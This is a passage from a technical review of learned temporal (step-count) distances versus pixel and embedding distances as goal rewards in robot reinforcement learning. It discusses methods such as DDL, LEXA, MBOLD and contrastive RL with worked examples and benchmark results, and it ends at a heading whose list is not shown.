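$$\mathcal{L}_d = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim[0,T],\ j\sim[i,T]}\Big[\big(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\big)^2\Big].$$

A network trained with squared error learns to predict an average, so if similar pairs of images were 4, 6 and 20 steps apart, it should predict 10.

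Because episodes end, this average is too low. Suppose the robot is at step 150 of a 200-step episode, and from there the policy needs 20 steps to reach the goal half the time and 100 steps the other half. The true average is 60, but only the 20-step cases finish in the remaining 50 steps, so the recorded average is 20. The bias is smaller for shorter distances, and Hartikainen and colleagues didn't find it a major limitation.

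The definition also counts every later visit to a state, not just the first. If the robot reaches the goal at step 50 and stays there until step 200, the image from step 40 forms pairs with goal images 10 to 160 steps later. The average gap is 85, although the goal was 10 steps away. HOLD reduced a similar error by subtracting $d(g,g)$.

### Fitting the distance and improving the policy

DDL alternates between learning the distance for its current policy and using that distance to improve the policy. Each round has four parts:

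1. The robot runs the current policy for one episode and stores the images.
2. The distance network trains on pairs of images from recent episodes.
3. The method, or a person, picks a goal $g$ from the recently recorded images.
4. The policy trains to minimise the sum of distances to that goal, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t d(s_t,g)\big]$.

The last part is ordinary reinforcement learning with the level reward $r=-d$. The goal is one the robot has already reached, because the distance network is reliable only on states like those in its training data. This choice also helps exploration. The robot learns to reach the known goal quickly, then takes random actions for the last tenth of the episode. It therefore explores from a place that random actions alone would rarely reach, and the new images can become later goals.

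A policy trained to minimize the sum of predicted distances to the goal can reach it in fewer steps than the policy the network learned from. Suppose the current policy takes six steps to the goal, passing through states at distances 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 21. If another action leads from the first state straight to the one at distance 2, the sum along the new route is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. The policy learns to take this shortcut, and in the next round the network learns that the first state is three steps from the goal.

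Hartikainen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same effect, no state's distance to the goal increases from one round to the next. If the distances stop changing, the policy takes the shortest path. The proof assumes exact distances, episodes that end at the goal, and a policy trained to its optimum in every round. In practice, the algorithm estimates the distances and trains the policy for a limited number of steps per round.

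### A risky path of two steps and a safe path of three

When actions have uncertain effects, counting only episodes that visited both states causes a serious error. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a choice between two paths. The risky path has one intermediate state, from which the robot reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise falls into a trap it can't leave. The safe path has two intermediate states and always leads to the goal. For the puck, the risky path might be a hard shove that usually sends it off the table, and the safe path might be a careful push.

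Suppose the risky path reaches the goal with probability $p = 0.1$. Out of 100 attempts, 10 reach the goal, each in two steps. The other 90 contain no image of the goal, so they provide no training pairs that end there. The network learns the average over the successful attempts, which is 2. It would learn the same distance if $p$ were 0.9. The safe path has a distance of 3, so the risky one looks shorter whatever its chance of success.

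A greedy policy chooses the action that leads to the state with the smallest distance to the goal. The intermediate state on the risky path is one step from the goal, while the first state on the safe path is two steps away. The policy therefore takes the risky path and fails 90% of the time.

DDL instead minimises the sum of distances over the whole episode, including the time spent in the trap. Suppose an episode covers ten states and the network gives the trap a distance of 5. The table omits the first state because it is the same for both paths.

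| Attempt | Probability | Sum of later distances |
|---|---|---|
| Risky path, reaches the goal | 10% | 1 |
| Risky path, falls into the trap | 90% | 1 + 8 × 5 = 41 |
| Safe path | 100% | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The distances add up to 37 on average along the risky path and to 3 along the safe path. With eight steps in the trap, any trap distance above about 0.28 makes the safe path better.

However, the regression can't learn the trap's distance, because no episode leads from the trap to the goal. The network's output for the trap depends on how it generalises from other images. If it predicts a short distance from a puck on the floor to the goal, the sum doesn't protect against the trap.

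Hartikainen and colleagues also give a formal argument for the sum, in which each state's distance counts all remaining steps, not only those of successful attempts. The sum therefore counts the first step once, the second twice, and so on. The safe path adds up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and ten steps without reaching the goal add up to 55. But the argument also counts terminal states as zero. If the trap is terminal, as in their example, a failed attempt adds up to only 1 + 2 = 3, less than the safe path. The sum discourages risk only if it keeps growing after the robot fails.

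Later work addresses the same problem in the distance itself. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that minimising the number of steps assumes that the agent always reaches the goal. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, replace the step count with a distance based on the discounted probability of being at the goal. For a path that takes $H$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$, and an agent that can stay at the goal, this comes to

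$$d = -\log\big(p\,\gamma^{H}\big).$$

Dividing the distance by $-\log\gamma$ converts it into steps. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the safe path is 3 steps long and the risky one about 231, because a 10% chance of success counts as 229 extra steps. The distance therefore takes failed attempts into account.

### Turning a valve with a nine-jointed hand

In the main test of DDL, a real robot hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. In the visual version of the task, the hand learned from colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with the learned distance as its only reward.

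Every 10,000 steps, or 50 full-length episodes, a human operator looked at the current goal image and the final images of the ten most recent episodes, and picked the one closest to the desired result as the goal. The operator made ten such choices in the first four hours of training, and the hand had learned the task after eight. It did about as well as the same learning algorithm with a hand-designed reward that used the true state. It also matched VICE, which trains a classifier on pictures of the finished state and was given 20 of them.

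The score was the valve's final angle, so the hand couldn't do well just by putting its fingers where the goal image showed them. But the ten choices made the problem easier than reaching a single photograph of the fully turned valve, a state that was probably missing from the early episodes. Each goal was an image the hand had recently recorded, so the distance network had relevant data, and the operator could pick harder goals as the hand improved. The experiment therefore supports using step counts mainly for goals within the robot's experience.

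Hartikainen and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on a simulated version of the task.

| Method | From state measurements | From images |
|---|---|---|
| Step-count regression, distances summed | learned | learned |
| Step-count regression, used greedily | failed | failed |
| Distance learned by bootstrapping | failed | failed |
| Reward of −1 per step until the goal | learned | failed |

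The bootstrapped version failed even with direct state measurements. Regression is simpler because its targets are recorded step counts, which don't change as the network trains. The failure was on one task with one form of bootstrapping, so it doesn't rule out better versions.

The reward of −1 per step corresponds to hindsight relabelling with goals chosen by preference. Its failure on images is consistent with the matching problem that affects sparse rewards. Earlier successes with relabelling often used goals described by about three numbers, such as an object's position, whereas each image here consists of 3,072 numbers.

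The two-path example can't explain why greedy use failed in the simulated tasks, because those tasks were deterministic. Hartikainen and colleagues say they "do not fully understand" why the sum works better there. Prediction errors are one plausible cause. After a single action, the true distances of good and bad next states may differ by only a step or two, so a network with errors of five steps would often rank them wrongly. Over a whole episode, the differences add up, and random errors partly cancel.

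DDL can also work without an operator by always choosing the recorded state with the largest distance from the start. Simulated legged robots trained this way learned to travel further than robots trained with DIAYN, which rewards a variety of distinguishable skills. This method is useful for exploration, but the experiment doesn't test whether a robot can reach a goal a user has chosen.

### Keeping the step counts up to date

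Since the distance depends on the policy, old episodes give outdated distances. Suppose the policy now needs 12 steps to reach the goal, but three quarters of the stored examples date from when it needed 60. The regression then learns to predict the average, 48. Recordings of aimless behaviour can exaggerate distances even more.

DDL therefore trains its distance network only on recent episodes, using a pool of 100,000 steps for the valve tasks and between 10,000 and 16,000 for the simulated running robots. The policy can still learn from older data. On the real hand, DDL needed about as much experience as learning from the hand-designed reward. But Hartikainen and colleagues consider the need for fresh data one of the main limitations, because it prevents them from training the distance network in advance on existing recordings.

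*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca et al., 2021) avoids much of this data collection by counting steps in imagined attempts. Its method, LEXA, first trains a world model on the robot's images. The current policy then acts inside the world model, producing as many up-to-date attempts as the distance network needs without moving the robot.

For two states $k$ steps apart in an imagined attempt of $H$ steps, the network learns

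$$d(\hat e_t,\hat e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H},$$

where $\hat e_t$ is the world model's prediction of the image embedding at time $t$. Using this embedding leaves out the memory of earlier frames that the world model's full state also contains. The reward is $-d(\hat e_t,e_g)$, with $e_g$ the embedding of the goal image. If $H$ is 15, for example, a pair of states six steps apart has a target of 0.4.

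Two states from the same imagined attempt are never more than $H$ steps apart. A network trained only on such pairs has no examples of distant states, and might predict a small distance to a goal on the far side of the room. LEXA therefore adds pairs from different trajectories and labels them with the maximum distance of 1. These negatives make up a tenth of the training examples.

The label is crude, because two trajectories can pass through nearly the same state. If a tenth of the examples of some pair were negatives and the rest correctly had a target of 0.2, the network would learn to predict 0.28. The network also predicts about the same distance for all states more than $H$ steps from the goal, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish nearer states from farther ones. LEXA's policy has to rely on its value function, a learned estimate of future rewards, to get within $H$ steps.

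Mendonca and colleagues tested both choices on a simulated arm with two bins and two blocks. The robot learned more slowly without negatives. Training the distance on stored real episodes instead of imagined ones slightly lowered final success. Both choices mattered most on the hardest tasks. The small overall drop with stored episodes suggests that somewhat outdated step counts can still be useful, at least in this environment.

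LEXA also outperformed a version of DDL built on the same world model, but Mendonca and colleagues attribute DDL's poor results largely to weak exploration, so the comparison doesn't show which distance is better. Within LEXA, the temporal distance beat cosine distance on tasks with objects, but not on tasks where the goal was a body pose.

### Step counts in 2026

*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still uses LEXA's form of the distance. It rewards a robot with minus the predicted number of steps to the goal, and trains the predictor on imagined attempts with the same targets of $k/H$. The robot starts with 10 or 20 demonstrations of a task and practises reaching later and later points in them. In each imagined attempt, the goal is a state $H$ steps further along a recorded trajectory, so it stays within the range the distance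 covers.

The method generally outperformed other ways of learning from demonstrations on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, and a version that took 64 by 64 pixel images performed similarly to the original. Duan and colleagues use a simpler measure to decide whether the robot has reached a point in a demonstration. On some tasks, this measure is the mean squared pixel error. Their ablations vary the choice of goals and the exploration method but keep the temporal distance, so it isn't clear how much the distance contributes.

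Step counting is also used with language-model agents. In *T2SPO*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) predict the number of remaining steps using labels from successful runs only, and combine this prediction with a reward for the final outcome.

Other recent work uses step counts as a planning cost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, left an existing world model unchanged and trained a small network to predict $|t_i-t_j|$, the time between two embeddings from the same recorded trajectory. In a simulated task where an agent had to find the doorway between two rooms, planning with the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings succeeded 7.0% of the time, and planning with the predicted time succeeded 96.7%. When they shuffled the time labels before training, success fell to zero, so the gain came from the step counts and not just the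 added network.

The planner picks the action sequence whose predicted end state has the smallest distance to the goal. This resembles the greedy use that failed in DDL, but the planner looks several actions ahead, so the outcomes of good and bad choices have had more time to diverge.

The training pairs also had to be far enough apart. With one trained world model, the planner succeeded in 97.5% of cases when the pairs covered whole episodes, but in only 35.0% when they were at most 50 steps apart. Short gaps are enough for LEXA because its value function carries information from beyond $H$ steps. Li and colleagues use the distance without such a value function, so the distance alone has to rank distant states correctly.

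Their recordings didn't come from a steadily improving policy, yet the time between two states had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest walkable route, and 0.78 for pairs whose route went through the doorway. Recordings with more wandering could give a less useful distance. Like VIP's distance, $|t_i-t_j|$ is the same in both directions, which suits an agent that can walk back through a door.

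## Estimating the shortest route instead of the average one

Suppose a robot's recordings contain two routes between the same pair of images, one of 4 steps and one of 20. A network trained by step-count regression predicts the average, 12, even though the robot could have taken the 4-step route both times. This overestimate is worst when the recordings come from random movement, because most routes are then detours.

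Bootstrapping trains the network to predict the length of the shortest route. The training target for a state is one step plus the smallest distance the network currently predicts after any available action. If the network correctly predicts that 3 steps remain after one step along the short passage and 19 after one step along the long passage, the target is 1 + min(3, 19) = 4.

Bootstrapping can also find routes that no recording contains, which researchers call stitching. Suppose that in one recording the arm moves from its rest position to a point behind the puck in 6 steps, then moves away without reaching the goal. In another, the arm starts at that point and pushes the puck to the goal in 5 steps. Regression has no example that leads from the rest position to the goal. Bootstrapping first learns that the goal is 5 steps from the point behind the puck, then passes this back one step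 at a time until the rest position has a distance of 11.

The drawback is that, unlike in regression, the network learns from its own predictions, and picking the smallest of several favours those that are too low. If three possible next states are all 10 steps from the goal, and the network predicts 8, 10 and 13, the target becomes 9 instead of 11. The error then carries over into the targets for earlier states.

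### A Q-function that counts steps

Stephen Tian and colleagues applied bootstrapping to camera images in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*. Their method, MBOLD, learns only from a fixed set of recordings. For the simulated tasks, these were 10,000 episodes of 30 random steps each.

The reward is 1 if the next image is identical to the goal image and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the goal. If $d$ is the smallest number of steps that remain after action $a$, the best possible return is

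$$Q(s,a,g) = \gamma^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \log_\gamma Q(s,a,g) = \frac{\ln Q(s,a,g)}{\ln \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $d$ = 10, for example, $Q$ is about 0.349, and $\ln 0.349 / \ln 0.9$ gives back 10. Training minimises the squared difference between $Q(s,a,g)$ and the target

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g,\\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

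Multiplying $Q$ by $\gamma$ adds one step to the distance, and the largest $Q$ corresponds to the shortest distance, so this is the same "one step plus the smallest remainder" rule.

Long distances are hard to estimate from $Q$ because $Q$ is small when the goal is far away. MBOLD used $\gamma$ = 0.8. At 2 steps, $Q$ is 0.64, and an error of 0.01 changes the distance by less than a tenth of a step. At 20 steps, $Q$ is about 0.0115, and the same error changes the estimate to about 17 or 29 steps, depending on its sign.

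Tian and colleagues also guarded against overly optimistic predictions. They trained two Q-functions and used the lower value, which means the longer distance, in each target. They added a penalty that lowers $Q$ for randomly chosen actions relative to recorded ones. The penalty raised success at sliding a door from 41% to 58% but made no significant difference on the other tasks.

### Goals that show the arm in the same place

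For half of its training examples, MBOLD uses hindsight relabelling, which sets the goal to an image from a few steps later in the same episode. It draws the number of steps from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.3, so in about 30% of these examples the goal is the next image and the reward is 1.

Like LEXA, MBOLD needs distant goals, which make up the other half of its examples. A random image from another episode would usually qualify, but the arm would usually be in a different place too, so the network could use the arm's position alone to recognise that the goal is distant.

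MBOLD instead searches all episodes for images in which the arm's joint angles nearly match those in the current image. The objects are then the main visible difference, so the network must use their positions to recognize that such a goal is far away. DISCERN chose its decoys at random, without matching the arm's position, so its classifier could succeed while ignoring the puck. MBOLD's search needs the robot's joint sensors during training but no measurement of the objects, and the trained distance function takes only images and an action as input.

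MBOLD applies the ordinary bootstrapped target to these goals, whereas LEXA labels them with a maximum distance. If the recordings contain pieces of a route to such a goal, MBOLD's estimate of its distance can still decrease.

### One planner, four costs

At test time, the planner samples 200 action sequences, each 13 steps long, and a video prediction model forecasts the images that would follow from each one. The planner scores each sequence by the Q-distance from its last predicted image to the goal image. It keeps the best 10, samples new sequences around them, and does this for three rounds.

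Tian and colleagues kept the video model and the search fixed and replaced this score with three others: pixel error, Euclidean distance between VAE codes, and a step-count regression trained on the same random recordings. The robot had to push an object to within 5 cm of its place in the goal image, with either no distractors or two. In the harder versions, the goal image showed the arm away from the object, so the robot had to push the object and then withdraw.

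The Q-distance gave the highest success rate on every pushing task. It reached 55.2% with one object, 44.8% with three, and 40.2% on the harder one-object task. Regression was competitive on some tasks but often overestimated distances, as expected from recordings of random movement. Same-pose goals improved the Q-distance on every task, especially the harder ones.

The comparison with regression is imperfect. The regression network was trained only on pairs from the same episode, so it lacked the same-pose goals, which may explain part of its deficit. Its labels were also capped at 10 steps, which reduced the overestimates but left the network unable to rank states more than 10 steps away.

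Tian and colleagues kept the goal image and the arm fixed, moved the object across the table, and plotted each distance as a heatmap. The Q-distance, the regression and the pixel error all had a minimum near the object's goal position. The regression's minimum was a narrow spike, which gives a planner little guidance from further away, while the Q-distance fell more gradually. Pixel error had a second, false minimum where the arm hid the object, so a planner minimizing it could push the object behind the arm and stop there. Because the arm never moved, the heatmaps don't show the additional problem with pixel error when most of it comes from a mismatch in the arm's position.

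### A real drawer

On a real Franka arm, MBOLD learned from 1,000 trajectories that an earlier exploration method had collected. A goal image specified each task, and success depended only on the drawer's final position.

| Task | Q-distance | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Close the drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With ten trials each, the difference in opening could easily be luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the difference in closing. Tian and colleagues point out that the robot can't close the drawer just by putting its arm where the goal image shows it. Moving the arm there still reduces the pixel error a great deal, so the planner can do that and leave the drawer open. In the opening task, an arm moving to the goal position may sometimes pull the drawer with it, which would explain the five successes.

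The Q-distance is less accurate at positioning the arm itself. When the only goal was to move the real arm to a given place, MBOLD ended 14 cm away on average, while pixel error ended 6.6 cm away. The same-pose goals are a likely cause, since they train the network to give less weight to the arm's position. In simulated pushing, the arm reached its goal position in 64.4% of attempts with these goals and 83.4% without them, but the version without them moved the objects less successfully. For goals that involved only the arm, the simulated success rates were 89.2% with them and 91.6% without them, so the same-pose goals may not explain the whole gap on the real robot.

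A Q-function normally provides a policy directly, because the robot can take the action with the highest value. This worked badly, even when Tian and colleagues tried 100 random actions at each step and took the best.

| Simulated task | Q-distance with planner | Q-function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push one object | 55.2% | 19.2% |
| Push one of three objects | 44.8% | 15.6% |
| Reach with the arm | 94.4% | 31.8% |

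They suspect that sparse rewards and fixed recordings make it hard to learn how much better one action is than another. Comparing outcomes 13 steps ahead makes the differences between actions larger, and longer forecasts helped, most on the harder tasks.

### Why the same idea failed on the valve

Regression succeeded on the simulated valve task of Hartikainen and colleagues, but bootstrapping failed. This is compatible with MBOLD's results because the two sets of experiments used the distance differently.

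The valve-turning hand learned online, using the predicted distance as the reward for its policy. The regression was trained on recent episodes, so the average route length it predicted fell as the policy improved. MBOLD used a fixed set of recordings of random behavior. A regression on such data keeps predicting the average length of random, indirect routes, however long it trains.

MBOLD's distance also didn't need to be as precise, because it was only used to rank the end points of 13-step forecasts. A policy trained on a bootstrapped distance depends on much finer differences, and MBOLD's own Q-function did poorly when it chose actions on its own. Neither experiment tested a bootstrapped distance with same-pose goals as the reward for a policy that learns online, so this combination might work.

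*Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) had already used Q-learned distances for planning, without a world model. It builds a graph of stored observations, linking those that are close together according to the learned distance. A search then finds the shortest path through the graph to the goal, and a goal-conditioned policy travels from each observation to the next. If the graph links only observations up to 4 steps apart, a goal 12 steps away requires at least three links, and the network never has to estimate the 12-step distance directly.

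Tian and colleagues tested this method on their recordings with a map of 2,000 images and a limit of 4 steps per link. The policy from Q-learning was again too weak and could not reach even the nearby images, so they replaced it with one trained to imitate the recorded actions. Success improved greatly but stayed below MBOLD's on the pushing tasks. A map also needs very many images to cover the possible arrangements of several movable objects.

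### How likely is the goal to come soon?

Contrastive reinforcement learning neither averages step counts nor bootstraps. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier on triples of an image $s$, an action $a$ and a second image $g$. In positive examples, $g$ comes from later in the same trajectory, $k$ steps ahead with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$. In negative examples, it is a random image from the store. The classifier's score is the product of two embeddings,

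$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g),$$

and for a perfectly trained classifier it equals

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g\,|\,s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Here $p(g\,|\,s,a)$ is the probability that an image drawn from the future in this way is the goal, and $p(g)$ is how common the goal image is overall. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that $p(g\,|\,s,a)$ is also a Q-function, for a reward proportional to the probability of being at the goal one step later. For a given goal, $p(g)$ does not depend on the robot's action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest value. The policy can use the score directly, without a separate reward.

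The opening example shows how the three estimates differ. Suppose the 4-step and the 20-step passage start with the same action, are equally common, and end as soon as the robot has reached the goal. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the probability is

$$p(g\,|\,s,a) = 0.1 \times \tfrac12\,(0.9^{3} + 0.9^{19}) \approx 0.043.$$

The contrastive estimate corresponds to a route that always takes about 9 steps, which is between the regression's 12 and the 4 found by bootstrapping. Unlike regression, it also takes failures into account. If half the recordings took 4 steps and the other half never reached the goal, the contrastive estimate would correspond to about 11 steps.

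However, the estimate describes the behaviour in the recordings. A policy trained on it picks a better next action, but the value of that action is calculated as if the robot then behaved as it did in the recordings. With fixed recordings, this gives one round of improvement. A robot that keeps collecting new data can repeat the process and improve further.

In simulated tasks with camera images, contrastive learning succeeded less than half the time at pushing a puck and at moving an object between bins. The alternatives, including ordinary Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, made no progress on either task. A variant that combined contrastive learning with bootstrapping was consistently among the best methods. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) applied contrastive learning to offline robot data, with images as both states and goals, and *PRTS* (2026) uses it in a robot system to avoid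 the errors of bootstrapping.

### Comparisons on shared tasks

*OGBench* (2024), a set of simulated tasks for learning from fixed recordings, lets researchers compare these methods on the same images, but it does not include step-count regression. The table shows success rates for a four-legged robot ("ant") in a large maze and a robot arm that moves cubes. The methods in the two bootstrapped columns use the same kind of value function, but in the second, the policy first chooses an intermediate goal and then an action to reach it.

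| Task, from images | Contrastive | Bootstrapped | Bootstrapped, with intermediate goals | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, long recordings | 84% | 5% | 53% | 4% |
| Ant, short recordings to be joined | 11% | 1% | 28% | 24% |
| Arm, one cube | 31% | 60% | 89% | 5% |
| Arm, two cubes | 2% | 10% | 39% | 1% |

The long maze recordings come from a competent controller that was travelling to goals, so its routes were good ones to estimate. Contrastive learning lost most of its success when the recordings were short pieces. Bootstrapping did better on the cubes. Intermediate goals made a large difference in every row, which again suggests that a bootstrapped distance can be useful even when a policy can't extract good single actions from it.

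The cube results are optimistic for an opaque arm in front of a camera, because *OGBench* made the arm transparent in the images so that it would never hide anything.

In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note that distances estimated from the recorded behaviour often beat Q-learning, even though they are not the shortest distances. It remains unclear whether detours in the recordings do more harm than the compounding errors of bootstrapping. Their method starts from a contrastive estimate and adjusts it towards the shortest distance. Shortest distances obey the triangle inequality and can differ by direction, so they use a network whose outputs always obey the inequality and can also differ by direction.

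The method treats "in state $s$, about to take action $a$" as a place of its own, written $(s,a)$. Choosing an action takes no time, so training pushes $d(s,(s,a))$ to zero. The triangle inequality then gives

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,(s,a)) + d((s,a),g) = d((s,a),g)$$

for every action, including the best one. The distance from $s$ therefore can't exceed the distance after the best action, even if the recordings usually show a worse one. A further condition links each action to the average over its possible outcomes, so that a lucky result doesn't pass for a short route.

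When the ant had to join short recordings in the large maze, this method succeeded 26.6% of the time from images, compared with 23.6% for plain imitation, 11.1% for contrastive learning and 0.8% for the bootstrapped value function. In the largest maze, with long recordings, contrastive learning did better, succeeding 47.2% of the time compared with 40.1% for this method.

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested how much stitching depends on bootstrapping, using a grid world where an agent carries boxes. The agent learned online, without camera images. In one test, it had practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, agents using bootstrapping succeeded almost every time, while those using contrastive learning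 did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the success rate with bootstrapping fell to 0%. The agent often carried one box ahead of the rest, which created an arrangement it had never seen.

In another test, the agent had practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. It had seen every intermediate arrangement during practice, and contrastive learning also generalised well. Enlarging the network helped more than switching to bootstrapping. For a robot with several objects on its table, which arrangements the recordings cover may therefore matter as much as the training rule.

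Other recent methods combine recorded step counts with bootstrapping. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses as its training target the smaller of the recorded number of steps and one step plus the network's own estimate of the rest. It also measures errors relative to the target, which favours short passages. If targets of 4 and 20 were equally common, this loss alone would lead the network to estimate about 4.6.

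*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded step counts as targets for short gaps. For longer gaps, the target is a few recorded steps plus the network's estimate of the rest. The loss penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. If it weighted them nine to one, targets of 4 and 20 steps would give an estimate of 5.6, compared with their average of 12.

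Their policy matched a planner that uses plain embedding distance on one simulated task, Push-T, and beat it by 14.7 to 30 percentage points on three others. It did best or tied for best on two of six further tasks, but on another, a maze where the agent is a moving point, it succeeded only 11.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% for imitation.

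## When matching appearance is enough

A robot has to learn a temporal distance from many attempts or recordings, and the learning can go wrong. The survey of reward models by Yu and colleagues still prefers it to comparing images, calling it "a more grounded reward signal". Most of the evidence supports this preference for objects that a robot has to push or pick up. For some other goals, comparing appearance works at least as well and requires no learned distance.

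### One agent, two distances

LEXA, the agent that counts steps in imagined attempts, allows an unusually direct comparison of the two distances because it can use either. It trains a world model on camera images and trains two policies inside that model. The explorer looks for scenes that the world model can't yet predict, and the achiever practises reaching images the robot has already recorded. Neither policy receives a task reward. At test time, the achiever must reach new goal images without further training.

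Mendonca and colleagues trained one version of the achiever with the predicted number of steps as its distance. The other version's reward was the cosine similarity between the world model's internal state for the current image, $s$, and its state for the goal image, $s_g$:

$$r = \frac{s^\top s_g}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert s_g\rVert}.$$

This compares embeddings rather than raw pixels, but the world model learns its states partly by reconstructing images, so scenes that look alike tend to have similar states.

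The benchmark has four simulated environments. In two, a walker and a four-legged robot each had to match 12 body poses, such as lying down or balancing, and success depended on the worst-placed joint. In the third, an arm had to move two blocks between two bins and leave them within 10 cm of their goal positions, though a few easier goals involved one block or only the arm. In the fourth, an arm had to operate one or two things in a kitchen, such as a light switch or a kettle, without disturbing the rest. The success rates are averages over the goals in each environment.

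| Environment | Cosine distance | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Blocks and bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Four-legged robot, poses | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Walker, poses | 73.1% | 36.7% |

In the pose tasks, only the robot's body has to change, and the policy controls it directly. Moving a leg closer to its goal position makes the image look more like the goal image, so similarity is already a good measure of progress. The step-counting network, by contrast, has to learn its distance from scratch.

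In the other two environments, the arm takes up much of the picture, so cosine distance rewards the policy mostly for positioning the arm. Temporal distance gives the arm little weight because the robot can move it back in a few steps. The results for individual goals fit this explanation. With cosine distance, the policy learned the simple bin goals and fell behind mainly on the three that involved both blocks. Temporal distance had its largest advantage in the kitchen, where there are more objects and they are harder to see.

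LEXA's world model may have represented the light switch despite the kitchen result. In the Meta-World tasks where Sakib and colleagues found that the arm dominates the embedding distance, a linear readout of the same embeddings still located the object accurately.

Temporal distance may have done so badly on poses partly because step counts are coarse. If a leg is slightly out of place, the robot may be only one or two steps from the goal, and a small prediction error hides the difference. Cosine similarity, by contrast, keeps rising until the pose matches. Poor exploration is an unlikely cause on the walker, because DDL, which also counts steps but explores less well, reached 40.0% there, about the same as LEXA with temporal distance.

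A user who needs one agent for all these environments would still do better with temporal distance. When Mendonca and colleagues trained a single LEXA agent on all of them, the temporal version made progress in every environment, but the cosine version made none in the kitchen.

### Cloth that fills the picture

Comparing raw pixels can also be enough for a task with an object, if the object is large. In *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation*, Hoque, Seita and colleagues (2020) had a robot smooth and fold a square cloth under an overhead camera. In each action, the robot grasps a point on the cloth, pulls it in some direction and lets go. A video prediction model, trained on random pulls in simulation, predicts the result of up to five actions. The planner looks for actions that minimise the Euclidean distance between the last predicted image and the goal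 image, over three colour channels and one depth channel.

Planning with this cost function worked about as well as a specialist policy trained to imitate a teacher that knew the cloth's exact shape. From the most crumpled starting positions in simulation, the planner spread the cloth over 89.3% of its target area, and the specialist policy reached 88.6%. On a real surgical robot, the two methods reached 75.6% and 75.2%, though with only five and ten trials.

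The simulated robot folded the cloth into a triangle in 18 of 20 trials when the cost function compared both colour and depth, in 10 when it compared colour alone, and in none when it compared depth alone.

Pixel error suits cloth because the cloth is the largest thing in the picture that changes, and because the error changes gradually as the cloth moves, unlike the error from a small puck that doesn't yet overlap its target. Suppose a flat cloth covers 40 by 40 pixels, has the same colour on both sides, and should end up folded along its diagonal. At first, 800 pixels show cloth where the goal image shows the table. Dragging one corner halfway to the opposite corner uncovers the table in 200 of them, so the number of wrong pixels falls by a quarter and the Euclidean distance by about 13%.

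In a follow-up, *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Physical Sequential Fabric Manipulation*, Hoque, Seita and colleagues (2021) compared pixel distance with a learned cost. They trained a network to predict from two images how far apart the cloth's points were in the simulator. With the same training data, video model and search method, the two costs performed similarly on smoothing (88.0% coverage with the learned cost, 84.4% with pixel distance) and on single folds (90% and 95% success, respectively).

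On a harder goal with two overlapping folds, the learned cost and pixel distance were each tested with two search methods. With one, the learned cost succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and pixel distance in 3, though this difference could be due to chance. With the other, both succeeded in 2 of 20. Hoque and colleagues suggest that pixel distance is enough for a plain square or triangle but can miss details in a more complex goal image.

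The real robot folded the cloth in 9 of 10 trials, following a plan based on pixel distance that was made in advance from a flat cloth. It used real images only to move its grasp to the nearest point on the cloth, and never compared them with the goal image. These trials are therefore weaker evidence for pixel comparison than the smoothing trials, which used real images for planning.

### Rope shapes and real objects

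The rope test of Xie and colleagues also suited pixel comparison, with five example images per goal and a clean, fixed background. They scored the result on 30 shapes by aligning the centres of the actual and desired ropes and averaging the distances between corresponding beads.

| Reward | Median error | Middle half of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
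| Learned goal classifier | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| True bead positions | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

Pixel distance did about as well as the autoencoder but much worse than a reward based on the true bead positions. The classifier closed most of that gap.

The way the goals were defined probably explains much of the difference. Each goal was a shape, and its five example images showed that shape in different places on the table and in different colours. Pixel distance compared the current image with the nearest example, so it penalised a correctly shaped rope that lay somewhere else. The classifier had been trained on 360 other shapes, so it could learn to ignore place and colour. That training required 11,800 images, so the classifier makes sense mainly for a robot that will have many different goals.

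Pixel distance did poorly on a real arm, and Xie and colleagues conclude that it doesn't work for real images with novel objects. However, their experiment changed more than the images. The real task required one object to be in a certain position relative to another, a goal that many pictures satisfy. They had also put the arm in random places when collecting images, because its position was irrelevant. Pixel distance could have failed for these reasons even with perfectly clean images.

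### A rule for choosing, and how it holds up

These experiments suggest comparing appearance, through pixels or embeddings, under three conditions:

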